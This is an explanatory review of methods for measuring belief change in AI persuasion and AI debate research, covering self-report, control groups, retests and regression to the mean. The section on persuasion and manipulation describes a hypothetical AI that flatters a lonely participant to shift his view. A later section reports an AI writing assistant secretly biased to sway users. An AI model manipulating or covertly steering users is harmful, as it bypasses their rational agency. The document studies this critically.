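# Measuring belief change in AI persuasion and debate studies without relying on self-report

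## What is measured and what counts as self-report

Research on AI persuasion tests whether text or conversation from an AI system changes what people believe and do. In AI debate, a related line of work, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a person or a weaker AI system decides between them. Researchers in both areas need to establish whether beliefs have changed, but they seldom do this by asking people whether or why the AI changed their minds. They mostly compare the beliefs people state before and after exposure. They also compare these people with others who were not exposed, measure beliefs again weeks later, observe what people do, or check answers against known facts.

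Ana, an invented participant, reads the statement "It is wrong to keep elephants in zoos" and marks her agreement at 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. She then talks for ten minutes with an AI system that argues in favour of zoos. Afterwards she marks her agreement with the same statement at 60. A researcher could ask her four different questions.

| Term | Question to Ana | A possible answer | What she must know to answer well |
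|---|---|---|---|
| Belief rating | How far do you agree with this statement now? | 60 | Her present view |
| Change report | Did your view change, and by how much? | "Yes, a little" | Her present view and her earlier one |
| Reason report | What changed it? | "The figures on breeding programmes" | Which parts of the conversation moved her |
| Endorsement | On reflection, do you approve of the way the AI changed your view? | "Yes, it gave me facts I had lacked" | How the AI influenced her, and what kinds of influence she accepts |

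The answers may not agree. Ana could forget that she had first marked 80, mark 60, and sincerely deny that her view had changed. She could credit the breeding figures when the AI's friendly tone was the main cause, and the mistake would not show in her two ratings. She could also be right about the change and its cause but still object to it, because she would rather not have a friendly tone determine her opinion of zoos.

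A belief rating is itself a self-report, and most of the "behavioural" measures in this literature still rely on belief ratings. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the evidence on AI risks, persuasion studies generally measure people's self-reported agreement with a statement before and after they encounter the AI's content. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* that existing work "overwhelmingly measures people's attitudes, not their behaviour". In before-and-after designs, the researcher calculates the change from two ratings and does not ask people how their beliefs changed or why.

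### Why a change report asks for more than a rating

The political scientists Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, set out the difference in the notation of causal inference. Let Y(1) be the attitude a person would express after receiving some information, and Y(0) the attitude the same person would express without it. The effect of the information on that person is

τ = Y(1) − Y(0).

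Ana's second belief rating gives only Y(1). Pollsters often ask instead whether a piece of news makes people more or less supportive of a policy, which is a question about the sign of τ. To answer it, Ana has to compare what she thinks now with what she would have thought without the news. There is evidence that people often get this counterfactual wrong.

Y(0) is the mark Ana would have given at the second asking if the conversation had been about something else. Her earlier 80 can't stand in for it, because ten minutes of thinking about elephants might have taken her to 75 without the AI. Ana could answer "is your view different from what it was?" from a good memory, but "did the conversation change your view?" also requires a judgement about causes.

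Some studies collect several kinds of report. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) took belief ratings on policy proposals before and after participants talked with a chatbot. It then asked them whether the conversation had changed their views on any proposal, yes or no, and invited them to explain. The yes-or-no item is a change report whose wording specifies the cause, and the explanation is a reason report. Participants also rated how accurate, compelling and enjoyable they found the chatbot. These ratings are close to endorsement but not equivalent to it, since a person can enjoy a conversation and later resent how it changed their opinions.

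Reason reports can also be numerical. Hackenburg and colleagues had participants rate, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that they had learned new information from the conversation. This rating is still the participant's own account, even though it looks like a measurement of how the persuasion worked.

### Actions at the far end

These measures differ in how much self-knowledge they require. Endorsement requires the most, followed by the reason report, the change report and the belief rating. Actions and scored answers require the least, because the researcher records what someone did, or whether they were right, without needing them to describe their state of mind.

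Signing a petition and giving money to a charity are both actions in this sense. Such measures are attractive because people can easily say things they wouldn't act on. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes beliefs that strongly inform what a person does from professed beliefs that serve a social purpose, such as showing which group the person belongs to. Barnes thinks the professed kind is probably easier to change and matters less. Ana's 60 could reflect either kind. If she had been about to sign a petition against the local elephant house and now declines, that suggests her new view has some influence on what she does.

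Participants may also change their answers to fit what they think the researchers want, which is called a demand effect. Ana can guess that the study is about persuasion, and she may lower her mark because she thinks the researchers want a lower one. Belief ratings are vulnerable to this because they are easy to change. Actions that cost money or require a real name and email address are less vulnerable, but not immune, because people also sign things to be polite.

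Actions are no cleaner a measure of belief than self-report. Ana might agree with a petition but refuse to sign it because she doesn't want the newsletters that would follow. An action is evidence of what a person was willing to do that day, which depends only partly on what they believe.

### Chance, comparison and time

Since nobody can observe Ana both with and without the conversation, researchers compare groups. They assign people to the groups at random, so that the groups differ at the outset only by luck. The control group skips the persuasion or has a neutral conversation instead. Hewitt and colleagues had their control group chat with the same AI models about travel. Half of their topics concerned AI chatbots, and merely using one might have shifted people's opinions of them.

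The treatment effect is the difference in average outcome between participants assigned to the persuasion group and those assigned to the control group. Suppose both groups start at an average of 80, and the persuasion group ends at 62 and the control group at 77. The persuasion group fell by 18 points, but it would probably have fallen by 3 without persuasion, so the treatment effect is −15. The control group's average is used to estimate the persuasion group's average Y(0), which cannot be observed.

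The standard reason for running an experiment is to avoid relying on people's own accounts of what influenced them. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of researchers on governance, gives the example of asking respondents directly how some information affects their support for a policy, and warns that the answers may be neither accurate nor truthful. Randomising who receives the information lets researchers estimate its effect without asking that question. However, the estimate is an average for the group. An average change of −15 could mean that everyone's score fell by 15 points, or that half the people's scores fell by 30 and the rest didn't change.

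A retest repeats the same measurement days, weeks or months later. If Ana marks 60 on the day of the conversation and 79 two months later, the conversation changed her answer that day, but perhaps not for much longer.

### Debates and their judges

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a model, reads the arguments and picks one answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this method. The proposal relies on human judgement to teach AI systems what people want, but many answers and actions are too complicated for a person to assess unaided. Debate therefore keeps the human as judge and has each AI system point out flaws in the other's case until the dispute comes down to a point the human can decide.

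In the original game, both systems see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements. The judge then names a winner, and the game is zero-sum. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". It also depends on judges changing their minds, possibly several times, whereas persuasion studies often treat a change of mind as a possible harm. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the judge prefers a holiday in Bali to one in Alaska, switches to Alaska on learning that a passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and switches back on hearing of an expedited passport service.

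To test whether a judge reaches the correct answer, researchers use a known-answer design. They ask questions whose answers they already know, so they can score each change of mind as right or wrong. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge had only their arguments and some verified quotations to go on. Hiding the text imitates a future in which AI systems know much more than the people supervising them.

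Khan and colleagues used consultancy as their comparison procedure. In consultancy, one AI argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong, and the judge can question it but hears no opponent. They ran each question twice, once with a consultant assigned the correct answer and once with a consultant assigned the incorrect one, so a judge who believed every consultant would be right half the time.

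When judges also answer before hearing any arguments, researchers can classify their changes of answer. A switch from a wrong answer to the right one is a beneficial update, and the reverse is a harmful update. The judge still states an answer, but researchers score it against the answer key without considering the judge's reasons. A switch to the right answer therefore counts as beneficial even if the judge made it because one debater sounded more confident.

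### Persuasion, manipulation and endorsement

Suppose another participant, Ben, also moves from 80 to 60. The AI gave Ana evidence about breeding programmes and answered her objections. With Ben, it detected that he was lonely, flattered him, and let him feel that he would lose its company if he disagreed. Most people would say that the AI persuaded Ana but manipulated Ben. Belief ratings, control groups and retests cannot distinguish the two cases.

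The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. It defines rational persuasion as using honest and rational arguments, so that people "authentically endorse their new beliefs". The word "persuasion" alone often covers both. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, draws a similar line. It allows evidence, demonstrations, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant, but rules out means that "bypass their rational agency". On this account, the fault in the AI's appeal to Ben's feelings is that his loneliness has no bearing on elephants.

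The line between rational persuasion and manipulation is contested. Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find that notions of manipulation differ in how they treat incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and that there is no consensus definition. El-Sayed and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, adopt a definition that requires covert influence, but note that at least one philosopher has offered counterexamples to that requirement. They add that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice because many conversations mix the two. An outside observer has difficulty separating them because intent is hard to attribute to an AI system, and whether an influence was covert depends on what the person noticed.

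That is one reason to ask the person. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by AI language models, quotes an earlier philosophical account: "when we learn we have been manipulated we feel played". The review describes the view that AI systems should leave people with conclusions they would authentically endorse as their own. The most ambitious version of this view aims for reflective equilibrium, where further reflection would not change the person's judgement.

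The proposal can be read as a test in which Ana and Ben find out what the AI did and are then asked whether they approve. Presumably Ana would approve and Ben would feel manipulated. They need to find out first because if Ben approved while still mistaking the flattery for friendship, his approval would show only that the flattery had worked. Jones and Bergen sketch one procedure with a built-in delay, in which a model recommends one of three articles and the user reads all three before judging how well the model understood and respected their preferences. Jones and Bergen also consider it a major challenge to get accurate information about such preferences.

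The test is appealing because it requires neither a known correct answer nor agreement about which way opinions should move. Hewitt and colleagues seek the same advantage by comparing the shifts that chatbots produce with those in deliberative polls, where a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions competing experts. They argue that these polls are a fair standard partly because participants change their minds mainly by recognising reasons they endorse. Hewitt and colleagues assume that the procedure leads to this endorsement, so participants don't have to report it.

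Ana's elephant question is a moral one with no agreed answer, so an answer key can't show whether her 20-point update was beneficial or harmful. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at the Oxford Internet Institute, pointed out that debate experiments had used tests with clearly right or wrong answers, which many questions lack. Irving and colleagues had worried from the start about whether debate could move people "away from initially wrong moral sentiments". Can ratings, control groups, retests, actions and scored answers still replace Ana's own endorsement, or do they leave out something only she can supply?

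## How well people report that, and why, their views changed

People's accounts of changing their minds have often proved wrong when checked. People can miss a change or misjudge its size, direction or cause. Ana could put her 20-point shift at 5 points, or say that the conversation had made her more opposed to zoos. A researcher could catch any mistake about the change itself by checking her earlier rating, but catching a mistake about the cause requires varying the suspected cause between people and seeing whether their views vary with it.

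### Forgetting the earlier view

In *Testing the Self-Perception Explanation of Dissonance Phenomena* (1970), Bem and McConnell asked students how much control they should have over the courses their university offered. A week later, the students wrote essays against their own position. Writing such an essay tends to shift people's views towards what they wrote, especially if they feel they chose to write it. Bem and McConnell then asked some students for their present view and others to recall their answer from the week before. The recalled answers resembled the students' new attitudes rather than their original ones, so students whose views had changed seemed to think they had always held the new view.

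Goethals and Reckman found the same thing with live persuasion in *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes* (1973). High-school students filled in a survey on 30 social issues, including the busing of children to integrate schools by race. One or two weeks later they discussed busing in small groups of like-minded students. Each group also included a student who worked for the experimenters and had prepared arguments for the other side. These arguments persuaded most of the students who had favoured busing to oppose it. The experimenters then asked everyone to recall their original answer, and warned them that they had it on file and would check. The students who had originally favoured busing recalled, on average, having opposed it. None said that the discussion had changed their position.

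Ordinary forgetting can't explain this, because students who had no such discussion recalled their answers accurately over the same interval. Embarrassment might explain some of it, since few teenagers like to admit that a classmate changed their minds, but the warning gave them a reason to be honest.

Reading can have a similar effect. In *Poor Metacognitive Awareness of Belief Change* (2018), Wolfe and Williams recorded people's beliefs about whether spanking effectively disciplines children, and later gave them a one-sided text that either agreed or disagreed with them. Those who read the opposing text changed their beliefs more and remembered their earlier beliefs less accurately, with errors leaning towards what they now believed. How well they had understood the text did not account for the errors. Even when this bias doesn't hide a change completely, it distorts the change's reported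 size. If Ana moves from 80 to 60 but remembers starting at 68, she'll report a shift of 8 points instead of 20.

People do not always understate change, however. Graham and Coppock summarise longitudinal research in which people recalled their past attitudes as closer to their present ones than they really were, but exaggerated how much their personalities had improved. They also quote a review concluding that people can overlook real changes and perceive ones that never happened. A plausible explanation is that people estimate their past state from their present one, using a rough idea of how much they ought to have changed. Most people expect their opinions to stay stable and themselves to improve.

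### Questions that ask for the change itself

Opinion polls often produce the opposite error. In 2017 a polling firm asked Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, a Republican candidate for the Senate, made them more or less likely to support him. Twenty-nine per cent said more likely. Graham and Coppock doubt that the allegations increased these voters' support for Moore. They think many were answering a different question, whether they supported him at all, and call this response substitution.

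They tested the idea with a little-known Minnesota state legislator, Tony Cornish, a Republican whom a Democratic colleague had accused of making inappropriate sexual comments. Some participants read a profile that included the accusation and said whether it made them more or less likely to support Cornish. Among Democrats, 87% said less likely. Among Republicans, 57% said it made no difference. Other participants were randomly assigned to read the profile with or without the accusation, then rated how likely they were to support him on a seven-point scale. The accusation made almost no difference to Democrats' ratings (0.02 points) but lowered Republicans' ratings by about two points. Participants' own reports of change therefore suggested that the accusation hurt Cornish mainly among Democrats, when it actually hurt him among Republicans. Presumably most of the Democrats would not have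 supported him anyway.

Another group rated their support before answering the change question. In this group, the share of Democrats who said the accusation had put them off fell to 63%. Fewer of them used the change question to express their dislike of Cornish once they had already expressed it in the support rating. Each group had only about 50 Democrats, but across all the topics tested this way, rating support first cut claims of any change by 10 percentage points.

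Graham and Coppock compared answers to the change question with the experimental results for ten pieces of information in each of two parties. The two methods gave opposite signs in 12 of the 20 cases. Random guessing would be wrong in about ten, but some of the experimental effects were so close to zero that their sign means little. When participants read a list of provisions in the 2017 tax law, for example, 70% of Republicans said it made them more supportive and none said less, while 58% of Democrats said it made them less supportive. The experiment found small effects in both parties, none of them statistically distinguishable from zero. The participants' mistake there was reporting a change that had hardly occurred, more than getting its direction wrong. Cases like Cornish's, where the people affected by a large effect mostly did not report it, are stronger evidence against the change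 question.

The same pattern appears with well-known events. Barari, Coppock and colleagues (2024), in *Did Trump's Indictments Rally His Base*, studied Donald Trump's federal indictment over classified documents. When asked directly, Republicans said the indictment had increased their support for Trump, and Democrats said the opposite.

Part of the error comes from how the question is asked. Graham and Coppock also tried a "counterfactual format", in which people state their present attitude and then estimate what it would have been without the information. This splits one hard task into two easier ones. It gave the wrong sign in 3 cases out of 20 instead of 12, though its estimate still differed significantly from the experiment's in 6. A later correction note, *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)*, withdraws the paper's statement that all three sign errors involved estimates indistinguishable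 from zero. In one of the three, Democrats reported that the accusation had reduced support for Cornish by half a point, but the experiment did not find a reduction.

Researchers can't correct people's reports of change by scaling them up or down. The students in the busing experiment denied a large change that had happened, and the poll respondents claimed changes that had not happened. The direction of the error depends on whether the question prompts people to defend their consistency or to show which side they are on.

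### Naming the cause

People's reports of their reasons have been criticised for longer, and most of the criticism goes back to Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In their best-known demonstration, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the best, though the pairs were identical. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, and explained their choice by the quality of the stockings. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it had affected them when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people asked for the cause of a judgement infer it from a plausible theory of what would cause such a judgement, rather than finding it by introspection. That is why, they argued, outsiders who only hear the situation described often give the same explanations.

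Smith and Miller objected in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978) that experimenters see the effect of a cause by comparing groups, while each participant sees only one condition. Failing to report a difference between groups is therefore hardly a failure of introspection. They also argued that Nisbett and Wilson's theory was difficult to refute, because any correct report could be explained as a participant's theory that happened to be right. In *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), Newell and Shanks offered another explanation of the stocking study. If shoppers inspected the pairs from left to right and kept the latest one unless an earlier one seemed better, position affected only the order of inspection. A shopper who denied choosing a pair because it was on the right would then have been telling the truth.

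Ericsson and Simon drew a more practical distinction in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). People report well on what they are attending to during a task, particularly if they think aloud or speak immediately afterwards. They report badly when someone asks them later why they acted as they did, or asks them to generalise about many occasions, because they then have to infer the answer. By this standard, Ana could report accurately that she had the breeding figures in mind when she moved the slider. She would be much less reliable on whether the same figures would have persuaded her if the AI had presented them coldly, since she never had that conversation.

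The results of choice blindness experiments are harder to explain away. In these experiments, researchers secretly swap a person's choice or answer for a different one and ask the person to explain it. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg gave 160 people a paper survey of moral statements. A concealed slip then reversed the wording of two statements, so that someone who had agreed with a principle now appeared to have agreed with its opposite. When the participants discussed their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the two reversals, and many argued fluently for the position they had rejected minutes earlier. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall and colleagues used the method on 162 Swedish voters before the 2010 general election, altering their answers on issues that divided the left and right blocs. The voters noticed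 no more than 22% of the altered answers.

Inventing reasons can also change people's attitudes. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg and colleagues found that participants corrected only about half of the altered answers. Their attitudes moved towards the false ones, and the shift was still present a week later, more so among people who had been asked to argue for the false attitudes. Asking people for their reasons can therefore change the belief the researcher is trying to measure.

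These experiments show that a person can give a sincere, detailed reason for a view without that reason having produced the view. They don't establish how often this happens after ordinary persuasion, where no one has lied to the person about what they said. *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (Petitmengin and colleagues, 2013) repeated an earlier version of the experiment, in which participants choose between photographs of faces. In the original, participants missed the swap about 80% of the time. When a trained interviewer first helped them to re-describe the moment of choosing, they caught it 80% of the time. People may therefore have some access to their reasons, but a text box at the end of an online survey gives them much less help than a guided interview.

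### Advice from a chatbot

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, tested whether people know how AI advice influences them, using a moral question with no agreed answer. They had noticed that ChatGPT, within weeks of its release, sometimes argued for and sometimes against sacrificing one life to save five. They showed each of 1,851 people in the United States one of these answers alongside a version of the trolley problem. In the "switch" version, a person can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In the "bridge" version, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger into the trolley's path. Half the participants learned that the advice came from ChatGPT, and the others believed it came from a moral advisor.

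The advice influenced participants' judgements in both dilemmas, and in the bridge case the majority view depended on which advice people had read. When Krügel and colleagues then asked participants whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice, 80 per cent said yes.

That percentage does not by itself show that anyone was wrong about being influenced, because advice can shift a group's verdict by moving a minority of its members. Participants' estimates of how they would have judged without advice are better evidence. Because participants were randomly assigned to read one of two opposing arguments, the two groups would have judged much alike without them. If the 20% who admitted an influence had been the people the advice moved, removing its effect from their answers should have closed the gap between the groups. The gap remained in both dilemmas, and in three of the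 four comparisons it did not measurably shrink. The exception was the bridge dilemma with advice from the supposed moral advisor, where people discounted only part of the influence.

Participants were somewhat more willing to suspect one another. They estimated that 67% of the others would have judged the same without advice.

This was in effect Graham and Coppock's counterfactual format, but here it did not make people's self-reports accurate. One reason for caution is that Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 participants (41% of the total) who could correctly identify both the advisor and the advice afterwards. They had planned this restriction in advance, but people who remember the advice well may be the ones who took it most seriously.

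The design has no group without advice, so it can't show which of the two arguments changed people's answers. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, included such a group in a study in Japan. Without advice, 50.5% of participants approved of diverting the trolley (the switch dilemma) and 22.5% approved of pushing the stranger (the bridge dilemma). Advice swayed answers to the switch dilemma but had no detectable effect on the bridge dilemma, where Krügel and colleagues had found that the majority view flipped with the advice. Ikeda's comparison is weaker than a randomised one because the 111 people in the no-advice group answered some weeks earlier and did all the tasks in one sitting.

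Ikeda also asked the advised participants what they would have chosen without advice, and counted them as influenced if that answer differed from their actual choice. By this measure, people who habitually doubt their own decisions were more likely to be influenced. But the American experiment gives good reason to distrust this measure. Self-doubting people may follow advice more, or they may just be more willing to admit it.

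### Writing with an opinionated assistant

People in the trolley studies knew they were reading advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) studied a less obvious influence by asking 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, built on GPT-3, that suggested ways to continue their sentences and that the researchers had secretly instructed to favour one side or the other. In a survey afterwards, 35% of those who wrote alone said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant favoured it. The critical assistant shifted views by a similar amount in the other direction, and both effects were about a fifth of a standard deviation.

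In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, human raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported its assigned side. Yet only 30% of participants whose opinion it opposed noticed that it was unbalanced, as did only 10% of those whose opinion it supported. When asked whether the assistant had "inspired or changed my thinking and argument", about 34% of participants whose opinion it supported said that it had, compared with about 20% of those whose opinion it opposed.

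Jakesch and colleagues conclude that participants were often unaware of both the model's opinion and its influence. The claim about the model's opinion is well supported, because the slant was in the text and most people missed it. The claim about influence is less secure. A rise from 35% to 45% requires only about one person in ten to have changed their answer, and more people than that reported an influence. If everyone who changed also reported being influenced, none of them were unaware of it. Ruling this out would require showing that opinions also shifted among people who denied any influence, as Krügel and colleagues' design allowed them to do. The question also conflates being inspired with being changed, and a person can find an assistant inspiring without changing any opinions.

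In the same experiment, Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end to ask participants what they had believed before taking part, because they feared that people asked beforehand would feel bound to stick to their answers. Random assignment should have made these earlier beliefs roughly equal across groups, but the assistants shifted participants' recollections of them by 14% of a standard deviation. Like the students in the busing discussion, some participants had apparently misremembered their new opinion as the one they held before. The researchers also used these recollections to sort participants into those the assistant agreed with and those it opposed. This makes the comparison between the two groups less reliable, because some people who seemed to have agreed with the assistant from the start may have been persuaded by it.

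*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), a larger follow-up, reported two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the AI's position, and most were unaware of its bias. The work appeared in a journal in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, its topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, so the effect is not limited to mild questions like the value of social media. Several researchers from the original study took part, so this is a strong extension but not an independent replication.

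### Perceived influence beside measured change

Two recent studies asked people to rate their beliefs and to report how much they felt they had been influenced. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people judged factual claims and controversial opinions on a slider from 0 to 100, read an AI reply, and set the slider again. They then rated from 0 to 100 how much the AI had influenced their decision. The replies varied in detail and in how confident they sounded. The table shows how far beliefs moved towards the AI's position, on average, and how much influence people felt.

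| Kind of task or reply | Movement towards the AI (points) | Perceived influence (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | 15.4 | 66.6 |
| Opinions | 10.9 | 54.5 |
| Hesitant tone | 10.6 | 56.7 |
| Neutral tone | 15.6 | 63.1 |
| Very confident tone | 13.2 | 61.9 |

The two measures rank the tasks and the tones in the same order, but the sizes of the differences don't match. Very confident replies felt nearly as influential as neutral ones but changed people's beliefs less. Neutral replies also led people to switch sides significantly more often than hesitant replies did, while very confident replies did not.

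This is the most encouraging result for self-report in the AI studies, but the conditions made accurate reporting unusually easy. Participants could still see their first mark on the slider when they set it for the second time, and were then asked about influence, so they could read the change off the screen instead of remembering it. The figures are also averages over many people, which can rise and fall together even if individuals judge their own cases badly.

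Wu and colleagues also found that participants misidentified which side the AI had taken in almost 10% of trials. In about three-quarters of those trials, the participant's belief moved away from the AI's actual position, compared with 13% of the other trials. Such a participant could correctly report that the AI had influenced them but be wrong about which side it had argued for.

In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer. In their Talk2AI project, 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with one of four AI models about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety over mathematics. After every conversation, they rated the strength of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had altered their views. Most people's conviction stayed high and steady. Their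 ratings of opinion change varied more, and many were in the upper-middle part of the scale. So each week, many participants said that the AI had altered their views considerably while standing by their original position.

Carrillo and colleagues give no correlation between the two ratings in their main text, so we don't know how closely the ratings match from person to person. A mismatch would not prove anyone wrong, because people can learn a great deal about climate change, feel that their view is different, and still hold the same conclusion as firmly as before. The conviction question asked about the strength of a person's original arguments, which is not quite a belief rating, and the study describes no control group to show how both answers might drift without persuasion. Carrillo and colleagues advise reading reported opinion change as a "subjective sense of having been influenced"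 rather than as a proxy for lasting belief change.

That advice also applies to the paper's title, which claims that AI persuades only "psychologically susceptible" people. The claim rests largely on who reported more opinion change, and trust in AI models best predicted those reports. Trusting people may really be easier to persuade, but they may also be quicker to credit an AI for thoughts they would have had anyway. Researchers can't separate these two explanations using reports of change.

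## Before-and-after ratings and control groups

Belief ratings avoid many of the problems with change reports, but it takes some care to turn them into a treatment effect.

### From two ratings to a treatment effect

Suppose a researcher finds 200 people who, like Ana, think it is wrong to keep elephants in zoos. She randomly assigns half of them to talk with the AI that defends zoos. The other half, the control group, talk with it about something else. Everyone rates the statement before and after the conversation. By chance, the two groups' average starting ratings differ slightly.

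| Group | Average first rating | Average second rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 82 | 62 | −20 |
| Control | 80 | 74 | −6 |

The simplest estimate subtracts the control group's second rating from the persuasion group's: 62 − 74 = −12. Random assignment makes this comparison fair on average, but here it is slightly off because the persuasion group started 2 points higher. Another method compares the two groups' changes: −20 − (−6) = −14. This subtracts the full 2-point lead, which slightly overcorrects, because people who start 2 points above others tend to end less than 2 points above them.

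With a regression, the researcher estimates from the data how much of the lead to remove. She fits the equation

second rating = a + b × persuasion + c × first rating + error,

where "persuasion" is 1 for people assigned to the persuasion and 0 for the control group. The number c is how much higher the second rating tends to be for each extra point on the first, among people in the same group. The number b is the treatment effect. For the averages above,

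b = (62 − 74) − c × (82 − 80),

so if c is 0.8, the estimated effect is −13.6.

If she could repeat the experiment many times, all three methods would give almost the same answer on average, but the answers would vary more with some methods than with others. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Covariate Adjustment* explains that measurements taken before random assignment predict part of the variation in outcomes, and that removing this part can be a cheaper way to gain precision than recruiting more people. A person's earlier rating of the same statement is usually an excellent predictor. The gain in precision depends on r, the correlation between the two ratings. If ratings are equally spread out both times, the variance of each estimate, relative to the simplest one, is as follows.

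| Method | Relative variance | If r = 0.8 | If r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare second ratings | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Compare changes | 2(1 − r) | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Regression on the first rating | 1 − r² | 0.36 | 0.84 |

If the two ratings correlate at 0.8, the first accounts for 64% of the variance in the second, and adjusting for it by regression leaves 36%. The variance of the estimated effect is inversely proportional to sample size, so 36 people per group with the adjustment give about the same precision as 100 without it. Comparing changes in rating is nearly as precise at this correlation, but below 0.5 it is less precise than ignoring the first rating, because subtracting the first rating adds its noise.

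*Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) reports three before-and-after experiments on each of three large American samples. Asking participants both before and after cut the standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty, by 31% to 48% compared with asking only afterwards. In theory, a correlation of 0.8 between the two ratings would cut it by 40%.

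### Regression to the mean

To test whether they can weaken a belief, persuasion researchers often recruit people who already hold it. The average rating in such a group will tend to fall even if nobody tries to persuade them, an effect called regression to the mean. A slider rating reflects a person's settled view, but also passing influences such as their mood, something they read that morning, or a careless click. These influences will have raised many of the very high ratings, and they will probably be gone when people rate the belief again.

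Suppose the whole population would rate the zoo statement at 40 on average, and the researcher selects people who average 80. If the two ratings correlate at 0.8 and are equally spread out, the expected second rating with no persuasion at all is

40 + 0.8 × (80 − 40) = 72.

If the persuasion group's rating falls from 80 to 60 and the control group's falls from 80 to 72, the treatment effect is a 12-point fall. Without the control group, the researcher would attribute the full 20-point fall to the AI.

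Selection also reduces the benefit of the first rating. When everyone starts near 80, first ratings barely differ, so they do little to predict who will end higher. The 36% figure is based on the full range of opinion and is too optimistic for a study of firm believers.

The problem affects *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* (Meyer, Enders and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,036 Americans. In street epistemology, a questioner asks people how they arrived at a belief and how reliable that method is, instead of arguing against the belief. Most participants rated seven conspiracy theories from 0 to 10, and for each of them the researchers picked a theory rated 6 or higher, as close to 8 as possible. They randomly assigned these participants to discuss the theory with the chatbot, write down their reasons for believing it, or write down their reservations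 about it. A fourth group wrote down reservations about an ordinary claim they agreed with, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism. Everyone then rated their statement again.

Ratings fell significantly in all four groups, and the size of the fall didn't differ significantly between any two. Meyer and colleagues conclude that reflection weakens belief, with or without a chatbot. But they can't tell how much of the fall reflection caused, because no group simply rated a statement twice. Each statement had been chosen because the person rated it highly, so some fall was likely anyway. The comparison between the chatbot and the writing tasks is sound because participants were randomly assigned, and it gives no sign that the chatbot lowered ratings more than writing did.

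Two of the study's other findings also fit this explanation. Ratings did not fall significantly among the people most inclined to see conspiracies in general, or among those who said it was extremely important to them that their view was accurate. People who tend to see conspiracies presumably rate most such theories highly, so an 8 is close to their usual rating and would fall back less. People with a firm view may also rate it more consistently from one minute to the next. Meyer and colleagues suggest instead that firm believers resist reflection, which may be right.

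### A website without a control group

Researchers who tested AI dialogues about conspiracy theories in a 2024 experiment also put their chatbot on a public website, DebunkBot. Visitors describe a theory they find credible, rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100, exchange several messages with the AI and rate their confidence again. Dollman (2025) found in *Debunkbot Analysis* that 61% were less certain afterwards, 23% gave the same rating and 17% were more certain.

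The 61% figure can't be taken as the share of people persuaded, because the site has no control group and asking for a theory people find convincing makes regression to the mean likely. Visitors also chose to come to the site, most who opened it never finished the conversation, and 34% of respondents withheld their data. Of those who gave their party, 68% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and more respondents had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma.

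The most common unchanged answers were 100 both times (9% of visitors), 0 both times (6%) and 50 both times (3%). The visitors who answered 0 did not believe the theory they had typed in. The slider starts at 50, so someone who clicks through without touching it will appear undecided, as Dollman points out. The default can also produce false persuasion, because if a visitor carefully marked 80 the first time and clicked through the second time, the data would show a 30-point fall.

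People in a randomly assigned control group would also click carelessly, so comparing the two groups would mostly cancel out the resulting false drops in ratings.

### What the control group does instead

A treatment effect is always relative to what the control group did, and researchers have several options.

| Control group's task | What the treatment effect then includes |
|---|---|
| No conversation, only the two ratings | Everything about the conversation, including the novelty of using an AI and the time spent thinking about zoos |
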